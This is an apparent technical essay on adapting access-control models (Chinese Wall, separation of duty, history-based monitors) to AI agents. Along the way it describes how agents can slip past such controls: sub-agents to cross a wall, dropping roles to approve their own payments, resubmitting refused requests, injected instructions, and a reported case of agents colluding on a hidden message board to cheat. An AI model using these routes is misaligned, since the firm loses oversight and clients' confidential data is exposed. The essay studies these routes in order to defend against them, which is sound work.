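When Brewer and Nash wrote their paper, the standard model of confidentiality was Bell-LaPadula, which came from military security. In that model, each file and each subject has a label with a level, such as "secret", and a set of categories. A subject may read a file only if the subject's label covers the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label covers everything the subject has read.

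Brewer and Nash claimed that this model can't express the Chinese Wall. They tried giving each company a category and assigning each subject one company from every class at the outset. For the advisory firm, there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 such assignments. Fixing the assignments keeps competitors' data apart, but subjects can no longer choose which companies' data to read. Giving every subject all the categories restores that choice but lets each subject read data from competing companies.

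Their practical example is an analyst who falls ill. Management wants a colleague to take over one of the analyst's clients, which is safe only if the colleague hasn't already read a competitor's files. Management can't check this from the colleague's label, which shows only what the colleague is allowed to read.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disputed the claim. A lattice is a set of labels in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both. Sandhu's labels have one entry for each conflict class, which is either a company or "unread". Combining two labels works like this:

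- [Alder, unread, unread] and [unread, Cedar, unread] give [Alder, Cedar, unread].
- [Alder, unread, unread] and [Birch, unread, unread] give a special top label, which no subject may hold.

The advisory firm has 60 ordinary labels, one for each read state, plus the top label.

Sandhu then separates the person from the programs that act for them. A person's label rises as they read about more companies and never comes down. Each time they log in, they choose a label at or below their own, and every program they start in that session keeps that label. A partner with the label [Alder, Cedar, unread] can open a session for Alder, for Cedar, for both, or with no client data. The partner writes Alder's report in the Alder session and Cedar's in the Cedar session.

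Sandhu argues that Brewer and Nash were wrong to apply the write rule to people. Under their version, a consultant with two clients can't enter anything into the system at all, so the system is useful only as a "read-only repository of confidential information". The rule also doesn't stop a dishonest consultant, who can still leak information by telephoning a newspaper. Sandhu thinks the system should trust the consultant and guard against a Trojan horse, a program with hidden harmful instructions that runs with the consultant's permissions.

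The two sides disagree less than it seems. Brewer and Nash were right that labels fixed at the start can't express the Chinese Wall rule, and Sandhu's solution works because the person's label changes with what they read. But Sandhu's objection to the write rule is convincing and applies well to agents. An agent that has read an attacker's web page is much like a program with a Trojan horse. It makes sense to apply the write rule to each of the agent's sessions and let the partner run several.

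### Conflicts that don't fit into classes

Conflict classes are based on the assumption that if Alder competes with Birch, and Birch competes with a third company, then Alder competes with the third company. Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, argued that this is often false. Suppose Alder sells only groceries, while Birch sells groceries and petrol and so also competes with a chain of filling stations. If the firm puts all three in one class, it bars Alder's agents from the filling stations' files even though Alder and the filling stations don't compete.

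Lin instead lists the pairs of companies that conflict. If Birch conflicts with both Alder and the filling stations, but those two don't conflict with each other, one subject can read Alder's and the filling stations' files while another reads Birch's. Two subjects can then cover all three companies, whereas putting the companies in a single conflict class would require three. Capozucca and colleagues note that researchers now generally accept Lin's point and that one Chinese Wall system for Unix uses a table of pairs.

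Sharifi instead asked how little a monitor can block while still keeping competitors' data apart. (The work also appeared as a conference paper, Sharifi and Tripunitara, 2013, *Least-restrictive enforcement of the Chinese wall security policy*.) In Sharifi's method, each subject and each file has a set of companies whose information may have reached it. Reading a file adds the file's set to the subject's, and writing to a file adds the subject's set to the file's. The monitor refuses a read or write only if the combined set would contain two companies in conflict.

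Here is how the three approaches handle the note about Alder's price, where session one has read Alder's and Cedar's files and session two has read Birch's and Cedar's:

| Approach | Session one writes the note in Cedar's folder | Session two tries to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer and Nash | Refused | There is no note to read |
| Sandhu | Refused, unless the file is labelled for both Alder and Cedar | Refused if there is such a file |
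| Sharifi | Allowed | Refused |

Sharifi's method blocks the least, but it allows one subject's writing to stop another from reading. Session two might lose access to a Cedar file it used yesterday because session one has added a sentence to it. Sharifi proves that any method that blocks as little as possible must have this property. An agent working for Birch could also learn from the refusal that someone with access to a competitor's data had been writing about Cedar.

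Sandhu's joint files seem the better choice for a firm whose agents write many notes. They need more planning, because someone has to create a file with the right label before the agent writes to it, but nobody loses access to a file they were already using.

### What happens when two clients share a context

The wall protects advice as well as secrets. Brewer and Nash's analyst may not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor, even if the analyst never repeats it. That knowledge could still make the advice worse, and an experiment in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (Gupta, Krier and Matlin, 2026) suggests that this can happen with language models.

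One model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, served two clients with opposite goals in the same conversation. The clients took turns and shared one cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process earlier text again. In one illustrative scenario, client A needs cash for payroll and client B wants long-term growth. Client A then asks the model to allocate its spare funds. The model can choose short-term treasury bills, which suit A; private equity funds that lock the money up for five years, which suit B; or a mixture.

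The researchers used 20 such scenario families and also swapped the goals between the clients. They counted a decision only if the model had chosen correctly when it served that client alone. Of the 150 eligible decisions, the model departed from the current client's goal in 22.0% (95% confidence interval 16.1–29.3%). It chose the other client's preferred option in 11.3% of the 150 decisions and the mixture in 10.7%.

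A filter on outgoing text would miss this problem, because a recommendation to buy private equity contains none of client B's secrets. Removing the shared cache isn't enough either. When the researchers had the model reprocess the whole conversation from text, it still chose the other client's option in 2.6% of early decisions, and in later decisions 7.7% of the time for client A and 15.8% for client B. The setups with and without the shared cache also formatted the conversation differently, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much the cache contributes.

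Some of the 22% may come from the longer conversation rather than the other client's goal, because the comparison model had seen only one client. To test the cause more directly, Gupta and colleagues erased parts of the cache. The model had departed from the current client's goal in 166 of a larger set of 640 decisions. Erasing some of the stored values for the other client's goal, in the model's middle layers, corrected 23 of these 166 and spoiled no correct decisions. Erasing the current client's goal had the opposite effect on the model's preferences in all 20 families. So the other client's goal does influence the decisions, though erasing part of it left most of the errors uncorrected.

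The experiment used one small model and clients whose goals were directly opposed. A stronger model might keep two clients apart more reliably, and clients with subtler conflicts might interfere with each other less, or less visibly. The 22% is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent at an advisory firm would go wrong. But it shows that a model may fail to separate two clients' interests even when the conversation makes clear which goal belongs to whom.

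### Choosing the subject

Brewer and Nash's rules require a subject whose history the monitor can track. For an AI agent, that subject could be the model, the session, the sub-agent or the customer the agent works for.

The model is too broad a choice of subject. Thousands of firms may use the same model, and reading a file doesn't change it. If the model were the subject, then once one agent had read Alder's files, no agent running on that model could ever work for Birch. A model trained on Alder's files is an exception, because the model itself has been exposed to them. Sandhu says that a user who has seen company information elsewhere should enter the system with a label that reflects it, and such a model should too.

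The session fits much better, because the exposure happens in its context. But two sessions are separate subjects only if they share nothing. If Alder's and Birch's sessions share the agent's long-term memory, or a conversation like the one in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, they are one subject.

The monitor must also identify which session is making each request. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that broad service accounts are not enough and that agents need their own identities. If all the firm's agents use one account, its history soon includes every client, and the monitor must either refuse almost everything or ignore the wall. Tallam also describes a company platform that failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently gave the session wider access. The engineers changed the platform to refuse the request instead. The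 monitor must likewise refuse any request it cannot tie to a session.

Sub-agents are riskier because an agent can use them to get around the wall. An agent could send one sub-agent to read Alder's files and another to read Birch's, then read both answers. Each sub-agent has obeyed the wall, but the agent now has information from both competitors. Brewer and Nash warned about a similar trick in 1989. If the rule counted each combination of user and program as a separate subject, a user could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. A sub-agent can therefore be treated as a separate subject only if its history passes to whoever receives its result. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, what a sub-agent reads at first narrows only its own label, then narrows the parent's label when the parent receives the result.

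The trick also works with people. A partner could run completely separate sessions for Alder and Birch, then read both reports. The firm therefore needs the wall at two levels, much as in Sandhu's scheme. Both rules should apply to each session, and the read rule should also apply to each person who receives results and to any memory that outlasts a session. A partner can then work for Alder and Cedar in separate sessions, but can't start a session for Birch.

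Sorting data by customer is useful, but tracking exposure by customer works poorly because several people and sessions may work for one customer and know different things. The monitor can also file a document under the wrong company, in which case the wall will protect the wrong client. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a related error in a retail test where two customers matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Showing the agents every match reduced both errors.

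Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that represent one party while talking to another whose interests may differ. If Alder's agent negotiates with Birch over a warehouse, it has to read Birch's messages. Those messages belong in Alder's dataset because Birch chose to send them to Alder's side. The agent still can't read Birch's confidential files at the advisory firm.

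### Can a model write a sanitised summary?

Advisers often need to compare a client with its industry, and Brewer and Nash allow this through sanitised information. They assume sanitisation is possible and don't discuss how to do it, but they warn that it needs enough data to stop anyone working out where the information came from.

In a small class there may never be enough. Suppose the agent reports only the average profit margin of the firm's two supermarkets. If Alder's margin is *a* and Birch's is *b*, the average is *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2. Birch knows *b*, so it can calculate

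*a* = 2*m* − *b*.

An average over the four banks is safer, because each bank can work out only the average of the other three. But three of them could still pool their figures and work out the fourth's.

Text is harder to sanitise than numbers. An agent can easily remove Alder's name from a summary, but the description "a grocery chain that needs to complete a purchase before its loan expires in March" may still identify it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose message reveals low stock or an urgent deadline. The message could weaken the company's bargaining position or breach its confidentiality obligations without quoting any document. Tallam cites work in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people, and considers it an unsolved problem in general what combined sources reveal.

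Under the write rule, a subject that has read any company's unsanitised data may not write to the sanitised dataset, so an agent that has read Alder's files can't declare its own summary sanitised. If the firm wants industry comparisons, ordinary code could calculate a few fixed statistics over a large enough group, and a person could decide whether to release them. Published accounts and news reports don't need sanitising, as long as the agent gets them from the public source and not from a client's folder.

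### When clients merge

Brewer and Nash's labels stay fixed, but companies can merge. If Alder and Birch become one company, the supermarket class has one member and the firm has eight clients instead of nine. The number of read states falls from 60 to 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, and the firm still needs at least four subjects because there are still four banks. No session loses access to any files, and some gain access to files that were closed to them. The main risk is that the firm removes the wall too early, while the supermarkets still compete and the deal could collapse.

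A merger between companies in different classes causes more trouble. Suppose Birch merges with Cedar, and the new company competes with Alder and with the other two airlines. Because a dataset can belong to only one class, the firm would have to put all four companies into a single class. Alder's agents would then lose access to the two airlines' files, even though Alder has never competed with an airline. The wall would have 5 × 5 = 25 read states. With Lin's pairs, an agent may still read about both Alder and one of those airlines, which gives 7 × 5 = 35 read states.

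Whichever method the firm uses, a session that read Alder's and Cedar's files before the merger now contains data from two competitors, although it never broke a rule. Capozucca and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one company takes on another's conflicts and some subjects lose permission to read files they could read before. They point out that their proof about information flow would no longer apply, because it assumes that read access never shrinks.

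Withdrawing read access would leave Cedar's data in the agent's context, so the firm should end the session and start a new one with either Alder's files or the merged company's. It should also check who has received the session's results, because the partner may now have information from both competitors too.

A planned purchase can create a conflict even earlier. If the company that Alder wants to buy is also a client of the firm, the two need a wall between them as soon as the firm learns of the plan, even though they may not compete. The firm has to add the pair quietly, because if an agent working for the smaller company suddenly received the message "access refused: conflict with Alder", it could guess what Alder was planning.

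## Keeping incompatible steps in different hands: separation of duty

Unlike the Chinese Wall rule, which limits what one agent may know, separation of duty limits how much of a sensitive process one agent may carry out. Suppose the advisory firm uses agents to pay its suppliers. An agent prepares a payment by entering the amount and bank account from an invoice. Someone then checks that the firm ordered and received the goods and approves the payment, and someone instructs the bank to pay. An agent with permission for all three steps could send the firm's money to anyone if it misread an invoice or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in one.

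David Clark and David Wilson made this rule central to commercial computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). A computer can't directly check that the goods on an invoice exist, so Clark and Wilson proposed splitting each operation into steps and giving each step to a different person. A false record then gets through only if several people make the same mistake or conspire. They also suggested choosing the people at random, so that nobody could plan a conspiracy in advance.

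### Five versions of the rule

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found that computer scientists used the term for several different rules. They describe each one in terms of roles, which are named sets of permissions such as "preparer" or "approver":

- Static: nobody may ever belong to two of the roles.
- Simple dynamic: one person may belong to several roles, but may not have two of them active at the same time.
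- Object-based: one person may use several roles at once, but may not act on a payment they have already acted on.
- Operational: one person's roles, taken together, may not include every step of the process.
- History-based: one person may have permission for every step, but may not carry out all of them on the same payment.

The differences show up when one person tries to do more than one step:

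| Version | May one person prepare and approve the same payment? | May one person do all three steps, each on a different payment? | Fewest people needed for one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | 3 |
| Simple dynamic | Yes, after switching roles | Yes, after switching roles | 1 |
| Object-based | No | Yes | 3 |
| Operational | Yes, if they can't also pay | No | 2 |
| History-based | Yes, unless the policy forbids that pair | Yes | 2 |

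Taken literally, the history-based version lets one agent both prepare and approve a payment, as long as another agent sends it to the bank. If the second agent only forwards approved payments, nobody has checked the first agent's work. The firm should therefore state which pairs of steps need different people, and Simon and Zurko's version can include such conditions.

Static separation is the simplest to enforce, but Nash and Poland argued in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that people in offices don't keep to one role. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help the clerks enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he or she entered. Nash and Poland proposed the object-based version to let one person do both jobs, but not on the same invoice.

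### Recording who did what

Nash and Poland enforce their rule by storing the history on the invoice. Each invoice has a label with one space for each type of step, and each space contains a user's name, "not yet executed" or "not permitted". Before anyone approves a payment, the monitor checks that they may approve payments, that the payment is ready for approval, and that their name doesn't appear beside another step. If someone later changes the bank account, the monitor can reset the approval to "not yet executed", so somebody has to approve the payment again.

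Simon and Zurko describe the history more generally as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and targets, and note that it extends the table that Brewer and Nash used for the Chinese Wall. Let *H*(*s*, *a*, *x*) be 1 if subject *s* has carried out action *a* on payment *x*, and 0 otherwise. An approver *s* may then approve *x* only if

*H*(*s*, prepare, *x*) = 0 and *H*(*s′*, prepare, *x*) = 1 for some other subject *s′*.

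So preparing a payment has two effects. It stops the preparer from approving that payment, and it allows other approvers to do so.

Offices also need a procedure for when the right person is absent. Suppose a supervisor has verified an invoice and is now the only person present who may authorise it. Nash and Poland let a colleague repeat the verification and replace the supervisor's name with their own, which frees the supervisor to authorise the payment. They warn that without some such procedure, staff will borrow each other's passwords. The procedure is risky with agents, because taking over responsibility for the verification means little when the colleague is another agent, and the first agent still has its original reasoning in its context. The firm can avoid this problem by starting a fresh session to authorise the payment.

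Nash and Poland also describe a hand-held device that financial institutions used to authorise payment instructions. Managers chose each day's authorising officers, and the device kept the two roles separate. But the manufacturer suggested that in small branches one person could do both jobs under two identities. Nash and Poland assume that some companies accepted this because colleagues in a small branch would notice any abuse. An agent has no such colleagues, so one with two accounts would pass the monitor's checks without any separation of duty.

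### When an agent drops a role

Simple dynamic separation is a poor fit for agents because it checks only which roles are active now. An agent could take the preparer role, enter a payment, drop that role and then take the approver role. The two roles are never active at the same time, so the monitor lets the agent approve its own payment. A history-based monitor would block the approval because its record shows that the agent prepared the payment.

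The same distinction matters for what an agent reads. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose session properties that are "sticky". Each permission has properties, such as access to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, or the ability to change or send something externally. A session acquires the properties of every permission it has held since it began, and keeps them after the monitor withdraws the permission. If the session's properties are Π and a new permission would add the set *Q*, the monitor refuses whenever

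*Pᵢ* ⊆ Π ∪ *Q*

for some forbidden combination *Pᵢ*. The main forbidden combination in their proposal is the one in Meta's Rule of Two.

In one example, a coding agent summarises issues in a public repository. One issue contains an injected instruction to publish the user's private code. Starting at minute 92, the agent gets permission to read eight private repositories. At minute 96 it asks to submit a change to a public repository, and the monitor refuses. The monitor withdraws all the private reading permissions just after minute 110, but it still refuses a second request to submit a change at minute 125.

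Conventional dynamic separation would have allowed the request at minute 125, because the agent's active permissions then covered only untrusted input, and adding external communication would not have completed the forbidden combination. But the private code could still have been in the agent's context. With sticky properties, the session still counts as having had access to sensitive data, so the monitor refuses the request.

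Sub-agents inherit these properties, and the agent can't clear them by asking for a new session, because the monitor creates one only when an owner starts a task. Parkinson and colleagues offer a proposal with an illustrative simulation, so there is no evidence yet of how often this approach would block useful work. One legitimate task it would block is moving private code into a public repository. A new session wouldn't help, because it would need access to the same private code. The owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to prepare a safe version of the code for a separate session.

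Sticky properties are cruder than the running label, because a session becomes "sensitive" as soon as it has permission to read private data, even if it never reads any. In return, the firm only has to label tools and permissions, not every document. Sticky properties are also too crude for payments. If "has prepared" and "has approved" were incompatible properties, a session that prepared one payment could never approve any other. The monitor instead needs a record for each invoice, as Nash and Poland proposed.

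### More agents don't always mean more separation

Separation of duty assumes that two subjects are separate decision-makers. A firm can create a second agent in seconds, but that agent may have the same powers as the first.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode) to measure whether adding an agent separates authority or replicates it. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. A new agent replicates authority if it can do alone something the first agent could already do alone. It separates authority only if both agents have to take part.

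In Codex's two approval modes, the main agent needed a reviewer to bring about 279 of the 597 possible outcomes. In full-access mode, it could bring about all 599 alone. Codex can start other agents, but they have the same permissions as the main agent, so they don't divide its authority. OpenCode's "Explore" helper, which looks through code, could bring about every outcome that the main agent could. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, adding a model as reviewer raised the average number of required participants from 1.01 to 1.99.

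Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full participant, however careless or dependent it is, so that last result would show the same nearly perfect separation even if every reviewer approved everything.

### Two agents can make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. Suppose the preparing agent accepts a false invoice with probability *p*₁ and the approving agent with probability *p*₂, and their mistakes have correlation *ρ*. Both accept it with probability

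*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the second agent's value depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between mistakes | False invoices that both accept | Share of the better agent's mistakes that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 (same model family) | 2.9% | 43% |
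| 0.69 (the maximum at these error rates) | 5.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open-weight models. The error rates are only an example. The models judged true and false statements rather than invoices, and the correlations come from probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity.

Using models from different companies, as many designers would to get independence, made little difference in these tests. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the firm would do better to look for an accurate approver than for one from a different company.

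Adding more agents has limited value too. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5.

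The second of these papers also compared two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Two sessions of one model share the same training, so their mistakes are probably even more alike. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors.

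### Giving the approver something different to check

What the approver reads matters as well as which model it uses. If it sees only the preparer's summary, it can't notice that the preparer misread the invoice. If it sees the preparer's whole context, that includes the preparer's mistaken reasoning and any injected instruction. It could read the original invoice in a fresh context, but it would still see any instruction an attacker had put in the invoice.

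Ordinary code can do part of the check by comparing the bank account with the supplier's existing record and the amount with the purchase order. Instructions in the invoice don't affect this code, and it doesn't share a language model's errors. The firm's staff can then review only the payments that fail the comparison or have nothing to compare with, such as a supplier's first invoice.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as already authorised, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. When the approver is an agent, the monitor should therefore give it the payment record and a fixed question, and leave out any message in which the preparer argues for approval.

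### Agents that approve each other's requests

Suppose agents A and B both prepare and approve payments, and each approves everything the other prepares. Every payment has two names on it, which satisfies the object-based rule, but neither agent has really checked any of them. People would have to trust each other and risk their jobs to arrange this, but two agents that have read the same injected instruction might do it without any agreement.

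Agents may also communicate when their designers think they can't. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for dangerous connections between agents before deployment. The method draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads and their combined permissions reach far enough across the company. Parisel assumes that influence can go both ways between any two agents that can exchange messages, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results. The method then searches each connected group for pairs of agents that could combine their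 permissions or manipulate each other's approvals.

The method will probably flag some harmless pairs, and no approver can be completely disconnected from the preparer, because the approver has to read the payment. But the method would help the firm find a pair like A and B, where influence and approval go in both directions.

A simpler protection is to give each agent session one fixed role. Nash and Poland rejected this approach, called static separation, because an office has few people and needs them to fill in for one another. Their objection is much weaker for agents, because a firm can start another approver session whenever it needs one. If approver sessions never prepare payments, A and B can't exchange approvals. They can still share errors or an injected instruction, so fixed roles don't replace the other checks.

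The firm must also stop an agent from avoiding approval by passing the job to a sub-agent. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), the monitor requires approval for an action if any agent along the chain of calls would need it. If an agent needs approval to make a payment and asks a sub-agent to make it instead, the payment still needs approval, even if the sub-agent could normally make it without approval.

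*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, restricts delegation more directly by letting an agent grant permissions to its children but never to itself. It also lets developers stop any one party from both writing and running a program, but doesn't require them to.

### Approvals that work only once

Separating the approver from the preparer achieves little if the preparer can change the payment after it is approved. When L3M separates writing a program from running it, the approval is tied to the program's exact bytes, so it no longer applies if even one character changes. The same method works for a payment if the approval covers the full record, including the amount, account and invoice number.

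An approval should also expire after one use. Otherwise an agent with a valid approval for a £4,000 payment could make the same payment again the next day, and nothing in the record would have changed. Before each payment, the monitor needs to check that the approval is unused, which is a small history condition.

Long tasks make this harder. Zhou and Zhang point out that someone may withdraw an approval or change a contact while a message is queued, so the monitor should check again just before it acts. They also note that a lost acknowledgement can leave an agent unsure whether a message arrived. In the same way, an agent might not know whether a bank has already made a payment. The monitor should mark the approval as used before it contacts the bank, and an agent that is unsure of the result should ask the bank what happened instead of trying again. This may delay a payment that never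 went through, but it is better than paying twice.

### A test of separated roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that puts four roles between an agent and the computer it controls. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the record. Jing compared eight variants, from no controls to the complete system, on 313 cases that included ordinary work, openly dangerous operations, attempts to get past the gate and changes made after approval.

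The main measure was how many of 117 workable attempts to get past the controls succeeded:

| Variant | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The complete system without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| The complete system with a sandbox | 7.7% |

The drop from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change regardless of how the agent words its command. A sandbox doesn't separate duties, so the full drop from 98.3% to 7.7% overstates the effect of separating roles. The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran 66 of the attempts against the real sandbox, 5 succeeded (7.6%). The two rates are close, but the model had predicted that different attempts would succeed.

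The complete system refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer places. A developer could probably avoid most of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same limits.

Jing also tested three models with no gate, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and instructed them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. They permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request, so the figure includes cases where a model followed the instruction and asked. It is realistic for an agent working alone overnight, but too high if a careful person answers the requests.

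Jing made the same assumption about the gate. Its main results therefore show how well the gate and sandbox work without an independent approver, and give little evidence of how much one would add. The experiment also excluded agents that conspire with each other.

The cases about approvals are more relevant to separation of duty. When the executor checked that a file was still the one the gate had approved, the system blocked 90.3% of changes made after approval, up from 61.3%. An early version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, but the system blocked all of them after approvals were limited to a single use. Apart from that check, the experiment hardly tested history rules, because the gate's decisions didn't depend on what the agent had read earlier.

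Jing's results suggest that the monitor should also record each refused payment and send any repeated request to a person. When Jing gave the three models the same case five times, their answers agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An agent might therefore get a refused payment approved by submitting it again. If an approver accepted a bad payment 5% of the time and each answer were independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

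## How much history the monitor must remember

Each kind of rule so far requires the monitor to store different information. Reader sets need a running label, the Chinese Wall needs a record of which companies a session has read, and separation of duty needs a record of who did what to each invoice. A designer could instead log every call in full, because storage is cheap. But someone still has to write the rules that use the log, and rules that use more of it are easier to get wrong and harder to check.

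A simple test shows whether a memory is large enough for a rule. As before, let *P(h)* be the set of calls that the monitor should permit after history *h*, and let *m(h)* be what it remembers of that history. The memory is large enough if, for any two permitted histories *h* and *h′*,

*m(h) = m(h′)* implies *P(h) = P(h′)*.

The monitor must also update its memory from each new event without looking back at the old ones. To prove that a memory is too small, it is enough to find two histories that leave the memory in the same state but require different decisions. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) compares monitors in essentially this way.

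Each row of this table has a rule that the memory in the row above cannot handle:

| What the monitor stores | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|
| A running label | Send data only to people who may read everything the session has read |
| The set of past events | Never open both Alder's and Birch's files |
| The order of events | Send only if a review has followed the latest reading |
| Counts | Send the report once |
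| Data values | Open an order only for the customer who has logged in |
| The lineage of each value | Pay only an account number that came from the supplier register |

### The running label

The running label has a forerunner in mobile code, meaning programs that a computer downloads and runs. In the early 2000s, Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime used a check called stack inspection. It normally permitted an action only if every function in progress had the right to perform it, including functions waiting for another to finish.

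Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, point out a gap. Suppose a trusted function A calls an untrusted function B, B finishes, and A then calls C to delete a file. B is no longer in progress, so the check ignores it, even though B may have changed which file A is about to delete. They propose keeping the current rights in a single variable and shrinking it whenever a piece of code runs:

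new rights = old rights ∩ rights of the code that runs.

If B has no right to delete files, nothing that runs after B has it either, unless trusted code explicitly restores it. The running label works the same way, except that the documents an agent has read limit its later access, rather than the code that has run. A finished sub-agent is much like B, because its answer stays in the context.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe the mechanism as safe but liable to stop properly authorised code, which is also the running label's main drawback. However, it needs very little memory, and nobody has to write rules about sequences of events. Most mistakes will be in the labels rather than the rules.

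### The set of past events

Reader sets and trust levels can't enforce the Chinese Wall. Suppose one session reads Alder's price file and the firm's memo on fees, while another reads Birch's price file and the same memo. Both end up with the label "partner and analyst; trusted". The first session may open more of Alder's files and the second may not, but the monitor must treat both sessions the same because their labels match. Sandhu's labels avoid the problem because they list the companies the subject has read about.

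Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998) proposed keeping a selective history of each downloaded program's requests, so that what the program could do would depend on its own behaviour and not only on where it came from. Fong describes a rule of this kind called one-out-of-*k* authorisation. Its standard example has three types of program. A browser may open network connections, an editor may open the user's files, and a shell may start other programs. All three may write to the screen.

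Let *H* be the set of requests a program has made so far, and let *C*₁, …, *Cₖ* be the sets of requests that each type may make. The monitor permits a new request *a* only if

*H* ∪ {*a*} ⊆ *Cᵢ* for at least one *i*.

A program that has only written to the screen could still become any of the three. Once it opens a network connection, it counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files. An agent could choose between doing web research and reading client files in the same way.

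Fong defines a shallow history automaton as a monitor that stores only the unordered set of past events, and proves that it can enforce the Chinese Wall. It can also enforce Biba's low-water mark, because the monitor can compute a subject's trust level from what the subject has read. Storing the set takes only one bit for each kind of event, and the advisory firm's nine clients give just 60 possible states.

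Fong also proves that stack inspection and the set of past events can each enforce rules that the other can't. The rule "no deletion while B is running" needs the stack, since the set still contains B after B has finished. The rule "no deletion once B has run" needs the set, since B leaves the stack when it finishes.

### Read, review, send

Suppose the firm requires a colleague to review the agent's work before the agent sends it to Alder. Compare two histories:

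1. read, review, send
2. review, read, send

In the second, the colleague approved a draft before the agent opened another file, so the review doesn't cover anything the agent added from that file. The firm should allow only the first. But just before the email goes out, the set of past events is {read, review} in both cases, so a shallow history automaton must treat them alike.

The monitor needs one fact about order, which is whether a review has taken place since the latest reading. A machine with two states can track it:

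| Current state | Read | Review | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unreviewed (start) | Allow; go to "unreviewed" | Allow; stay | Allow; stay |
| Unreviewed | Allow; stay | Allow; go to "nothing unreviewed" | Refuse |

The first history moves to "unreviewed" and back, so the monitor allows the email. The second ends in "unreviewed", so the monitor refuses it.

This is a security automaton, which *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines as a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of possible inputs and a transition function. The monitor feeds each proposed step to the automaton and allows the step only if the current state has a transition for it. Schneider's first example, which forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, also has two states, but the automaton cannot return from the second to the first.

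Temporal logic can state the same rule as a formula. Let □ mean "at every step", and let *x* **S** *y* mean "*y* has happened, and *x* has been true ever since". The rule is

□ (send → ¬(¬review **S** read)).

In words, whenever the agent sends something, it must not be the case that it has read something with no review since. A rule writer could easily produce a simpler formula:

□ (send → ◆ review),

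where ◆ means "at some earlier point". It sounds right, because every email needs an earlier review, but it accepts "review, read, send". It also lets one review on Monday cover everything the agent sends that week. Anyone who writes such a rule should therefore test it on a few sequences that it ought to refuse.

A policy with a correct formula can still define its events incorrectly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that "send" has to cover them all. An agent can send a message through web searches, calendar invitations and edits to shared documents.

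Fong also considers a monitor that stores a set but sometimes deletes events from it. If it deletes "review" whenever the agent reads something, the set is enough to enforce this rule. Nash and Poland's invoice labels work similarly when a changed bank account resets the approval. Deleting events doesn't work for every rule. Two kinds of event give four possible sets but eight possible sequences of three events, so at least two of those sequences must leave the monitor with the same set. If each event carried its position in the history, a set could record any order, but it would then be a complete log.

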